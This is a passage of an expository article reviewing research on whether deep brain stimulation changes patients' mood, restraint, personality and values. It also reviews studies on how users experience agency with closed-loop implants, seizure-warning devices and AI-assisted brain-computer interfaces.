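Doctors can usually end such a state by lowering the stimulation or using a higher contact, but at least one patient has had to choose between mania and immobility. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and da Silva, 2024) describes a man whose mania and psychosis continued for six weeks after his doctors turned off the stimulation. He needed hospital care, lithium and an antipsychotic before they could gradually reintroduce it. The review links this to possible rewiring of the stimulated circuits. If so, stimulation may have caused a change that persists after it stops.

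Milder effects on mood can be welcome. The 24 patients in *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* reported better mood and less anxiety and apathy when stimulation was on. A patient may buy more things simply because he is no longer miserable.

### Choosing before the evidence is in

The theory behind weaker restraint is more exact. Frank (2006), in *Hold your horses*, used a computer model of the basal ganglia to argue that the subthalamic nucleus acts as a temporary brake, delaying the response when two options both look good until the brain has time to compare them. A paper with the same main title tested the idea on patients the following year.

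Participants in that experiment chose between symbols with different chances of reward. Some pairs were easy to separate, but others created conflict because both symbols were likely to be rewarded, with, say, an 80% and a 70% chance. Healthy older people, patients without implants and patients whose stimulators were off all slowed down for the difficult pairs. Frank, Samanta and colleagues reported in *Hold your horses* that patients sped up when the current was on. Medication made no difference to this, but it did make patients worse at learning from bad outcomes.

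A simple model of decision-making helps to show what stimulation changes. Imagine that the brain keeps a running tally of evidence for two options, starting at zero. The tally drifts toward the better option at an average rate *v*, but noise pushes it up and down. The person commits when the tally reaches +*a*, for the better option, or −*a*, for the worse one. If the noise has a variance of one unit per second, then:

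- the chance of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*));
- the average time to decide is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*) seconds.

In an easy choice, with *v* = 2 and *a* = 1, a person is right 98% of the time and needs about half a second. In a hard choice the evidence is weaker, with *v* = 0.5. A careful person raises the threshold to *a* = 2, takes about 3 seconds and is right 88% of the time. If stimulation keeps the threshold at *a* = 1, he answers in 0.9 seconds and is right only 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the point is general. The person still wants what he wanted before, but he gets it less often because he stops comparing the options too soon.

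Herz, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, fitted a model of this kind to data from seven patients, who judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On hard trials 8% of the dots moved together, compared with 50% on easy ones. Without stimulation, patients took 677 milliseconds longer on the hard trials and raised their thresholds. The team also used a stimulator that switched itself on and off during the task, which let them compare trials by when the current flowed. Stimulation stopped the threshold from rising only if it came between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. It did not clearly change the drift rate.

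In the engineer's case, *a* is how long he hesitates over a clock, and *v* reflects how much better one option looks to him. A new liking or value should change *v*. However, we can infer little about values from the lack of such a change here, because people have no preference about which way the dots move.

The effect was also modest. Stimulation reduced the extra time on hard trials by about 7% and did not measurably increase errors. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) found that without conflict, time pressure or reward, stimulation did not change how thresholds fall as a decision goes on. The weaker brake seems to matter mainly when a person has a reason to hesitate.

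### Fewer gamblers after surgery

Surgery more often relieves compulsive gambling and shopping than causes it, which is surprising if stimulation weakens restraint. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) combined 12 studies covering 582 patients. The share with an impulse-control disorder, such as uncontrolled gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, fell from 28% before surgery to 6% six to twelve months afterwards. Among the 162 patients who had such a disorder beforehand, 86% improved and 68% recovered fully. Another 38 patients developed one for the first time, though in most of them it passed.

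Lower doses of medication are the most likely reason that impulsive and compulsive behaviour falls after stimulation. Dopamine drugs multiply the odds of such behaviour by 2 to 3.5, and successful stimulation lets doctors cut the dose, by an average of 73% in one study that Scherrer and colleagues cite. The fall therefore shows that the whole treatment often helps, but not what the current does by itself.

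A 2024 review by Herz and colleagues reconciles the clinical and laboratory findings by distinguishing between kinds of impulsivity. Dopamine drugs make the benefits of a choice seem larger and its drawbacks smaller, which can lead to a gambling problem. Stimulation makes patients deliberate for less time, but the riskiest result may be that they jump up from a chair despite poor balance. Deciding quickly may even favour old habits, which tend to be cautious in people with Parkinson's.

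Experiments on patience support the distinction. The usual test offers a small reward now or a larger one later. Scherrer and colleagues found four such studies, with 108 patients, and stimulation did not make people less willing to wait in any of them. *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making* (Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2016) found the same in 40 patients. *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* gave 20 patients three tests with the drugs and stimulation each on and off. Together, the drugs and stimulation made patients worse at holding back a response, but did not affect their patience or how much information they gathered before deciding.

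Other results conflict. *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation and impulsivity in Parkinson's disease* (Lo Buono, Lucà Trombetta and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 studies that used 16 different tasks. Some attributed impulsivity to the stimulation and others to the drugs. The results on risk-taking are especially confusing. Researchers in Valerie Voon's laboratory found that stimulating the lower contacts made patients seek more risk, according to the *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. But *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* found that one-second bursts of stimulation to the right subthalamic nucleus made people more averse to risk.

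The position of the electrode probably explains part of the disagreement. Scherrer and colleagues describe an experiment on patients whose two electrodes happened to sit at different depths, so researchers could compare stimulation at the higher and lower sites in the same person. Only stimulation at the lower site impaired restraint. With samples this small, a difference of a few millimetres in a handful of patients could reverse a result.

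Patients often gain weight after this surgery. In one study of 18 patients in Lo Buono's review, the weight gain was associated with wanting low-calorie food more, but not with enjoying food more. People can evidently want something more without enjoying it more, so what they buy is poor evidence of what they enjoy, let alone of what they think is worthwhile.

### Other causes, and slow changes

Reducing medication may also cause mood changes that look like effects of the implant. Lellis and colleagues cite a trial whose investigators suspected that a sudden cut in dopamine drugs had contributed to depression after surgery. The disease can also lower mood as it advances, and the operation itself may do harm. One patient became psychotic before his device was switched on, and his doctors suspected tiny injuries from inserting the electrodes.

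Recovery can also change what a person wants. A man who can tie his shoelaces again after ten years may book a cruise, flirt with a neighbour and lose patience with a wife who still cuts up his food. He has good reasons for all of this, and it can happen without the stimulator affecting his limbic loop.

Comparing the same patient with the current on and off removes many of these doubts but adds another. With the current off, the tremor and stiffness return, and a patient may choose differently just because they feel wretched. Short bursts within a single session avoid this problem, which is why the experiment with the dots is so informative. But this method works only for effects that come and go in a fraction of a second. Mr B.'s liking took months to appear, and a change of values might take years. Scherrer and colleagues propose testing a large group on and off medication before surgery,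 and on and off both medication and stimulation afterwards. They knew of no study that had done this.

The evidence is therefore strongest for mood, where elation can begin within a minute of switching on the implant. It is also good for restraint, at least when options conflict. For a lasting new liking, the main support here is one man's change in musical taste. None of these experiments shows that a patient's values changed, and few could have, because they did not ask patients what they considered important. When neuroscientists write that the striatum assigns "value" to an action, they mean roughly how rewarding the action is expected to be, not how worthwhile the person thinks it is.

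Mr B. comes closest, since music went from a minor pleasure to a large part of his life. But whenever the battery failed, he drifted back to the Rolling Stones, apparently without a struggle. Someone who had come to think Johnny Cash important would probably have noticed and minded that he had stopped listening to him.

Changes in mood and restraint could still change a person's values indirectly. A patient whose stimulator keeps him slightly elated for five years may make friends, purchases and promises that he would not have made in his old mood, and he may come to care about the life that results. No one has tested this. If it happens, switching off the stimulator might restore his old mood but not his old values.

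## How often do brain implants change personality or values?

The debate about DBS and personality began largely with patients whose operations had succeeded. Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, interviewed and tested 29 people with Parkinson's before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after it. The patients moved much better, managed daily tasks more easily and reported a higher quality of life, and their cognitive scores had not changed significantly. But their social adjustment did not improve. Marital conflict arose in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working went back to work. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease: the doctor is happy, the patient less so?* (Agid, Schüpbach and colleagues, 2006), by some of the same researchers, also describes these difficulties.

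Marital conflict doesn't show that anyone's personality changed. A man who has looked after his wife's pills, money and appointments for years may feel useless when she starts managing them herself. Researchers call the difficulty of going from chronically ill to suddenly well the burden of normality. Some of the 24 couples might also have quarrelled without the operation, since one partner had a progressive disease. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many.

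Philosophers nevertheless wrote a great deal about stimulation and the self. *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that the idea that stimulation changes personality had become "an unchallenged narrative". A 2018 reply by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, summarized the review as finding significant evidence of a link in only 12.5% of first-hand studies. All eight primary studies of such changes lacked a control group. Gilbert and his co-authors also noted that both 2006 papers attributed the changes to the difficulty of returning to ordinary life, or to psychiatric symptoms that the illness had masked, rather than directly to the current.

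### Why switching the device off may not reveal the cause

Pugh and colleagues agreed that these changes seem to be relatively rare, but objected that better trials might still fail to show what causes them. They imagined comparing patients with the stimulator on and off, and described three possible results.

| | Stimulator on | Stimulator off | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario A** | Symptoms no better, personality changed | Change absent | The current causes the change directly. |
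| **Scenario B** | Symptoms better, personality unchanged | Change absent | Relief from symptoms need not change personality. |
| **Scenario C** | Symptoms better, personality changed | Change absent | Either the current or the relief could be the cause. |

Most reported changes resemble scenario C, because they accompany a successful treatment. Suppose an implant stops a woman's tremor and she becomes talkative, and when it is switched off she shakes and goes quiet again. The current may have made her talkative directly, or she may have kept quiet before because the shaking embarrassed her. Both explanations predict the same result, so repeating the test would not distinguish them.

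To separate the effects of stimulation from those of symptom relief, researchers would need a group whose symptoms had improved just as much, from the same starting point, without active stimulation. Hardly anyone qualifies, because doctors typically offer deep brain stimulation (DBS) after other treatments have failed. Some people who had surgery to destroy a small area of brain tissue could qualify. But that surgery is irreversible, and in Parkinson's it helps less than DBS and has more adverse effects, so assigning patients to it just to answer this question would be hard to defend.

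Newer electrodes that can steer the current partly solve this problem. If redirecting the current slightly makes the woman less talkative while still controlling her tremor, the current was probably reaching tissue outside the target. But if the two effects always appear and disappear together, her doctors face scenario C again.

Pugh and colleagues think the cause of a change matters less than the change itself. That seems right in the clinic, since a patient whose marriage breaks up has lost it whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting how an implant would affect healthy people. They have no illness to recover from, so patients' experiences are a good guide only to the effects that come directly from the current.

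### What the personality questionnaires found

The broadest review of Parkinson's patients, by Wilt and colleagues, found very little evidence that any personality trait changes after deep brain stimulation (DBS). For most traits, studies either found no change or contradicted one another. The one randomised trial they found, which measured the five main traits, showed no change in conscientiousness or emotional stability, and mixed evidence of a fall in extraversion, agreeableness and openness. Of three studies of impulsivity, one found an increase, one found no change and one had mixed results.

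Most of these studies were too small to rule out modest changes. As a rule of thumb, a before-and-after study of *n* patients has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 2.8/√*n*, measured in standard deviations of the individual changes. With 20 patients, that is about 0.63 standard deviations, which is large for a personality trait. For the same chance of detecting a change of 0.2, a study would need nearly 200 patients.

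An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a study by Jean-Luc Houeto and colleagues in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. The average change across those patients could easily be near zero, even though most of them had changed. But another study by the same researchers, using a different questionnaire, found no change in traits.

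There is much less evidence on goals and values. Several studies found that patients became better able to pursue work, leisure and a social life, which shows that they were reaching their goals, not that they had adopted new ones. Only one line of research in the review tracked how important patients considered such goals, which is the closest any of the reviewed work came to measuring values. The ratings moved in both directions. Only a few interview studies looked at patients' life stories, and they found that some patients felt better about themselves while others felt estranged.

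### The characteristics patients most feared losing

Some members of the same Cleveland group later let patients decide what to measure. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) approached 58 consecutive patients whom the Cleveland Clinic had cleared for surgery. Of these, 49 completed the study, each with a care partner, usually a spouse. On average, the patients were 62 and had lived with a Parkinson's diagnosis for nine years.

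Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients most often named cheerful and sociable qualities, such as humour, optimism and friendliness, followed by mental abilities and a mixed group of virtues that included integrity and faith in God. The patient and the care partner then separately marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each characteristic, and they repeated the ratings 6 and 12 months after surgery.

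Patients' and partners' ratings both rose on average, but the partners' evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for a chi-squared of 6.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the degrees of freedom.

Merner and colleagues counted individual changes by comparing ratings before surgery with those at six months and looking for shifts of at least one standard deviation. In the patients' own ratings, 23 patients gained on at least one characteristic, 4 lost, and the other 22 showed no change that large. Care partners' ratings were similar, with gains in 21 patients and losses in 4. But patients and partners did not always report the same losses. Each group reported five, and at most three could have been the same because the rest were in different categories.

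Four of 49 patients is 8% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 19%). Even those four may not have lost anything, because people's self-ratings vary from one occasion to the next. If repeated ratings correlate at *r*, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of the ratings. Merner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between 6 and 12 months for the average of the three ratings. If single ratings were as reliable, about 4% would fall by a full standard deviation by chance, or roughly 6 of the 147 ratings. The patients recorded 5 such falls. They also recorded 38 gains, too many for chance to plausibly explain.

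It is less clear that the implant caused those gains, because the study had no comparison group. People waiting for brain surgery may rate themselves low because they are anxious, then rate themselves higher once it is over. Doctors also change patients' drugs after the operation, which could also affect the ratings. The gains did not correlate significantly with improvement in movement, which counts against the idea that patients were just pleased to be moving better, but a study this size could miss a weak correlation. The average ratings also moved towards those patients gave for their earlier selves, so the treatment may have restored characteristics that the disease had weakened.

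A greater difficulty for studying values is that the ratings measured how far patients showed a characteristic, not whether they still valued it. A woman who listed her generosity might keep giving to charity out of habit after she had stopped caring about it, and her rating would stay the same. The ratings could also miss a new value, because patients chose the three characteristics before surgery. An advantage of that timing is that the people who stood to lose those qualities set the standard, but the later ratings still came partly from patients whose outlook might have changed.

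Merner and colleagues also argue that talk of lost identity can stigmatise people who have implants and deter others from an effective treatment. Their results are good evidence against telling a patient with Parkinson's that she will probably lose what she likes most about herself.

### When patients and relatives disagree

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, reached a more negative result by a different method. They studied 17 people with deep brain stimulation (DBS) and 15 who received levodopa, a dopamine drug, through a pump into the intestine. Patients and close relatives judged in retrospect whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began.

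Among the DBS patients, 12 said they had become less extraverted, 11 less conscientious and 11 more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Their relatives mostly agreed, and 14 of them said the patient had become more neurotic. But eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, which covers qualities such as trust and helpfulness, while relatives tended to see a decrease. It is unclear how many relatives reported this decrease, because the figure is four in the abstract and seven in the main text.

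Relatives may notice changes that patients miss. *Becoming more oneself?* cites a study of 40 people with Parkinson's whose relatives described them as less thoughtful and more impulsive three months after surgery. The patients did not report these changes in themselves. Stimulation that weakens a person's restraint may also make them less likely to notice the effect. But relatives aren't neutral. If a husband does less of what his wife asks, she may sincerely think he has become less helpful, even if he feels more helpful than ever.

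The pump patients changed too, although they had no electrodes in their brains. Ten of the 15 said they had become less conscientious, and 11 relatives agreed. Eleven relatives also saw more neuroticism. So people can report such changes without brain stimulation, perhaps because of the disease, the drugs or the passage of time. But the comparison can't rule out an effect of DBS itself, because patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments and the typical DBS patient had been on treatment for four years, compared with six months for the pump group.

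The method may also overstate how common change is. Scharfenort and colleagues scored each characteristic as −1, 0 or +1 and counted a trait as changed if the total was not zero. Extraversion had eight characteristics, so someone who marked one as decreased and seven as unchanged counted as less extraverted. Only 24 of the 67 patients first invited ended up in the study, and the other 8 participants came from a later project. Respondents also had to remember what someone had been like years earlier.

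The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A man who became more anxious but stayed as funny as ever would be counted as having lost something in the Scandinavian study but not in the Cleveland one. But the Cleveland figures are a better guide to how often patients lose what they care about, because Merner and colleagues recorded a baseline before surgery and Scharfenort and colleagues did not. The Cleveland figures cover only the first year, and the individual counts only the first six months. *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, based on interviews with patients and family caregivers, reports that a few people became more impulsive, irritable, selfish or withdrawn, and that some of these changes disappeared within months while others lasted.

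### When change is part of the treatment

Doctors generally treat a change in personality as a side effect when the patient has Parkinson's, but in psychiatry it may be part of getting better. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that as stimulation suppresses a patient's obsessions, she may become freer to act on her own desires. A rise in sociability on a questionnaire could then show that the treatment was working.

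For *Becoming more oneself?*, Sanneke de Haan interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder between 6 months and nearly 8 years after brain implant surgery. Thirteen felt more like themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less like herself. These figures don't show how common each outcome is, because de Haan chose people for their varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at describing theirs.

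One of the thirteen, called Adrian in the study, is Mr B., the man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash. He thought he had become the person he would have been if his illness had not started when he was 13. His wife was glad he suffered less but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he annoyed people. The couple tried other settings, but his compulsions returned immediately.

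Nine participants compared themselves with how they had been before they fell ill, which is difficult for someone who fell ill as a child. Adrian had no adult life before his illness to compare with his new one. He noticed that some of his new habits resembled his father's and took this as a sign that the habits were really his own. Another participant judged a change to be her own if she felt good about it. By that test, almost any change that also lifted her mood would count as her own.

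De Haan and her colleagues concluded that patients' behaviour had often changed considerably, while their values and convictions had mostly stayed the same. Several said they held the same opinions as before but now dared to voice them. This is some of the best evidence that a treatment can greatly change how people act without giving them new values, although it relies on the patients' own accounts.

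One participant, called Janet, fits the pattern less well. She had become much less interested in other people and had lost several friends. Before the operation, she said, she had cared more about keeping a friendship than about how a remark made her feel. Now she would speak up, and if she ended up with no friends, there was nothing she could do about it. That sounds like a change in her values. She disliked parts of the change but thought it reflected who she really was, because the illness had made her adapt too much to others.

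The evidence on depression comes from a smaller study. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six patients and five caregivers before surgery and again at least nine months after stimulation began, though one patient did not give a second interview. Two patients who had clearly benefited felt that their old selves had come back. Those who had not benefited felt fundamentally unchanged, apart from one patient's manic episodes. Patients and caregivers also reported new irritability or anger in three cases, which they attributed to particular stimulation settings, disappointment with the treatment or the strain of rejoining social life.

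Personality questionnaires have also given conflicting results in patients with depression. Thomson and colleagues compare two studies of about 20 patients each, with electrodes in different places. In one, neuroticism fell and extraversion rose as the depression lifted. In the other, personality scores stayed the same for five years even though patients' depression had improved. Severe depression itself raises neuroticism and lowers extraversion, so the changes in the first study may just reflect recovery. To explain the unchanged scores, the second team suggested that long depression leaves a lasting "scar" on personality.

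Before his operation, one of Thomson's patients, called Christopher in the paper, worried that he might lose his values and come out "like Jekyll and Hyde", a kind of change that most studies don't measure. He decided that he and his wife would just have to cope. Months later he said he was definitely back to the man he had been 20 years earlier. His wife agreed that he was more like the Christopher she had known, "just a little bit more self-centred", which she put down to years of illness in which everything had revolved around him.

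None of these studies gives a rate for changes in values. There are only individual cases, such as Janet's. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* mentions another possible case, a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome. After DBS greatly reduced her symptoms, she preferred what she called her more "normal" self, but her family worried because her political and religious views had changed. The stimulation may have altered her convictions, or she may, like some of de Haan's patients, have finally felt free to voice opinions she already held.

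## Who is acting when software shares control with the brain?

Most of the patients described so far had stimulators with fixed settings. The effects of a closed-loop device are harder to separate from the user's own reactions, because its software responds to the user's brain activity. If a woman's mood lifts, the cause may be good news, the stimulation, or the device's response to her brain's reaction to the news.

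### Sense, classify, act, adapt

Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease, now in clinical use, goes through four steps:

1. Sense: the implanted electrodes record the brain rhythm that tracks the symptoms.
2. Classify: software compares the strength of the rhythm with a threshold and labels the moment as one that needs more current or less.
3. Act: the stimulator raises or lowers the current, within limits that a clinician has set.
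4. Adapt: over weeks or months, the clinician or the software revises the threshold as more recordings come in.

Brown argues in *Modulating Agency* (2019) that the design of each component reflects the assumptions and biases of the people and institutions behind it. In Parkinson's this may do little harm, since a patient can see her tremor return if the threshold is wrong. But in depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, someone has to decide which brain activity counts as illness.

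For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on adaptive DBS. One of them imagined a device that monitors for signs of hypomania, mistakes a patient's happy weekend at a family wedding for an episode, and cuts the stimulation, leaving the patient depressed again.

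Such mistakes could be common even with a good classifier. Suppose a patient is hypomanic 2% of the time, and the software catches 90% of those moments but also flags 5% of her ordinary ones. Then 1.8% of all readings are correct alarms and 4.9% are false alarms. In nearly three-quarters of the cases where the device dampened her mood, she would not have been hypomanic.

Of the 23 researchers, 65% raised concerns about automatic adjustment and 57% about patients' autonomy and control. One suggested that the device could alert the patient before turning itself down and let her override the change. Another thought it wise that patients could only switch their devices on or off, because someone who could adjust the stimulation of their own reward circuits might abuse it. An override would be least useful to a patient who really was hypomanic, since most of the patients who became elated in Chen's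 voltage tests had no insight into their elation.

Brown objects to describing a stimulator as an outside force that either gives people agency or takes it away. Some people who use deep brain stimulation (DBS) for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder cannot tell whether an action was their own or a side effect, and he thinks they are better described as working out a partnership with the device. He calls the skill this requires an "agential competence". The idea suits a stimulator that delivers constant stimulation, because users can learn its effects. It is harder to see how someone could develop the same skill with software that keeps revising its own rules.

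### An implant that only gives warnings

A seizure-advisory implant senses and classifies brain activity but leaves the action to the user. In the first human trial, surgeons in Australia placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. The electrodes recorded brain activity without stimulating it, and an algorithm fitted to each patient estimated whether a seizure was likely. A hand-held device displayed the warning so the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

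For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. They asked open-ended questions and grouped the answers into themes. Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One said he could "push on and do what I wanted to do", which included playing cricket. A fifth ignored the warnings.

The sixth, called Patient 3 in the paper, became depressed. She had been having seizures since she was 16 and had mostly pretended that the epilepsy didn't exist. Now the device was always beeping and red. She felt she had no control over what she would do. She also felt different from other people all the time, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. She had been depressed before, so the implant may have worsened an existing vulnerability. Still, the device seems to have badly disturbed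 how she saw herself, even though it only supplied information.

Patient 6, one of the four who gained confidence, had the opposite experience. The device felt alien at first, then like a teddy bear that was there every night, and finally like part of her. "It became me," she said, and "with this device I found myself." She slept better, baked and bathed safely, and thought she made better decisions. She also felt that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues thought might reflect a distorted view of her abilities. They acknowledge that interviews can't show whether such feelings are accurate. Being able to bathe without fear of drowning gave her some reason to feel more capable. But she had come to depend on the predictions, and she could lose a lot if someone removed the implant against her wishes.

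*Narrative Devices* argues that the analysis of these interviews takes too narrow a view of how such information can affect identity, because it finds a changed sense of self in only two of the six people. The cricketer said the device had not changed him as a person. But if he takes up activities that epilepsy had ruled out, he may eventually tell a different story about his life, which would be a change in narrative identity even if he never described it as one.

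Each person was interviewed only once, after surgery, so the study can't show how common any of these reactions is. There is little else to compare it with. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) found 36 studies that had interviewed users, 26 of them about DBS. The studies focused mostly on usability and other technical matters and gave relatively little attention to agency or self-perception.

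### Splitting the steering with an AI

In a brain-computer interface (BCI) that moves a cursor or a robotic arm, software can also take over part of the action. It guesses where the user wants to go and helps to steer there. A simple way to combine the two is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *a*) *u*_user + *a* *u*_AI

Here *u*_user is the direction decoded from the user's brain, *u*_AI is the AI's output direction, and *a* is the AI's share of control, between 0 and 1. If *u*_user is 30 degrees left, *u*_AI is 10 degrees right, and *a* is 0.6, the cursor moves 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 degrees left.

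The formula gives the same result whatever the user wanted, so whether the AI helps or interferes depends on his intention. If he was trying to reach a target 10 degrees to the right and noise distorted his signal, the AI has cut his error from 40 degrees to 16. If he wanted something 30 degrees to the left, the AI has added an error of 24 degrees.

The value of *a* also determines how hard it is to overrule the AI. At 0.6, a user who wants the cursor to go 30 degrees left has to aim 90 degrees left to make up for the AI's pull. At 0.9, he would have to aim 390 degrees left, which is impossible because it is more than a full turn.

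Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a similar AI copilot with an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records brain activity through the scalp. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. A camera-based AI inferred the goal from the decoded movements and helped the participants reach it. The paralysed man finished the arm task in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not finish it without the AI.

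*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that with the copilot, the healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate and the paralysed man at 3.9 times his. His success rate with the arm was 93%.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that it had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. He also thought that the AI helped "without taking control away from the user". That is plausible for these tasks, because the experimenters assigned the goals, and a copilot that guesses an assigned goal correctly can hardly go against the user's wishes. A kitchen would be a harder test, because someone who reaches towards a shelf may want the biscuits,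 the tea or the medicine, or may not have decided yet, and a copilot acting on a confident guess could make the choice for them.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a shared kitchen that offers three levels of help: assisted remote control, shared autonomy and full automation. The paper argues that many existing systems automate so much that users feel less empowered. But more automation doesn't necessarily reduce every kind of agency. A taxi passenger doesn't steer, but she still decides where to go. Choosing the goal matters more to a person's values than choosing the arm's path, so software that predicts goals needs more scrutiny than software that only steadies a shaky movement.

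### Feeling in control without being in control

Researchers test whether users notice when software takes over in two ways. They can ask people directly, with a yes-or-no question or a rating scale, but people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes. The indirect method relies on an illusion called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and hears a tone a moment later, the gap seems shorter if she pressed it voluntarily than if, say, a magnetic pulse to her brain made her finger move. Researchers treat the shortened gap as a sign that she felt she caused the tone.

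In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) used the direct method with 15 healthy people. The participants wore EEG caps and imagined clenching their left or right hand to move a cursor in the direction shown on the screen. After each trial, they said whether they had felt in control of the cursor. The experimenters secretly interfered in several ways.

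| What moved the cursor | Share of trials in which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Their decoded brain signals, with no delay | 84% |
| Their signals, 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Their signals, with left and right reversed | 20% to 34%, depending on the delay |
| A random path unrelated to their brain activity | 39% |

In about two-fifths of the random trials, people felt they were controlling a cursor that their brain activity had not influenced. Individuals varied widely, but what they saw explained most of their answers. They usually felt in control if the cursor moved the right way more than about 65% of the time. How well they had produced the right brain signals made almost no further difference. Someone whose signals pointed the wrong way could feel in control because the reversal happened to correct them.

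This is close to what a good copilot does. The result suggests that a copilot that correctly predicts the user's goal could make the user feel more in control while reducing their actual share of the control. This is an inference, because Evans and colleagues did not test a copilot. Their participants were also beginners using a slow, noisy system, and they had little to judge by except the screen. Even so, they felt in control more than twice as often when they actually were in control.

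*How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) used both methods. In the first experiment, 27 people pressed a key with their own finger, and later made a robotic hand press it by imagining a movement. A tone followed each press, and they estimated the time between the two. With the robotic hand, they also rated from 0 to 10 how far the movement had followed their will. Those whose brain signals the software classified more accurately felt more in control, though nobody had told them their accuracy scores. This fits the findings of Evans and colleagues, since a more accurate decoder also makes the hand move when the user expects it to.

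On average, people estimated about the same gap for the real and the robotic hand, so Caspar and colleagues concluded that the lack of bodily feedback had not weakened the sense of agency. But the results differed by delay. At the shortest delay, people judged the gap to be 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one, which suggests stronger binding for the real hand. At the longest delay, they judged the gap to be longer with their own hand. Everyone also used their own hand first and was more tired by the time they used the robotic one. The estimated gaps did not track the ratings of control from trial to trial, so the two methods may not measure the same thing.

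The evidence from implants comes from intensive work with very few people. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) studied a man with tetraplegia whose implant detected the hand movement he was attempting. A sleeve of electrodes on his arm then stimulated the muscles to produce it. In some trials the sleeve made his hand do the opposite, closing it when he tried to open it. A virtual hand on a screen also either matched the movement he attempted or didn't. After each trial the team asked him, "Was it you who generated the movement?"

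When his real hand and the virtual one both did what he had attempted, he almost always said the movement was his, and when both did the opposite, he almost always said it wasn't. When only one hand did what he had attempted, his answers varied. In those trials, the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the hand moved helped predict his answer. Whether he claimed a doubtful movement as his own therefore depended partly on the earlier state of his brain. But he was not easily fooled when he could both see and feel that the movement was wrong, whereas someone controlling only a cursor has to rely on sight.

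The same kind of equipment can separate an intention from the movement that normally follows it. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, asked a man with a brain implant to watch a fast clock and report when he had intended to squeeze a ball, or when his hand had moved. When he intended to squeeze and the sleeve moved his hand, the intention and the movement seemed only 71 milliseconds apart. When the sleeve closed his hand without his intending it, the movement seemed to come about 170 milliseconds later than an intended one. When he intended to squeeze and the sleeve stayed off, the intention seemed to come about 200 milliseconds earlier than when the sleeve moved his hand. Intention and movement evidently seem closer together in time to a person when both are present, even though a machine links them.

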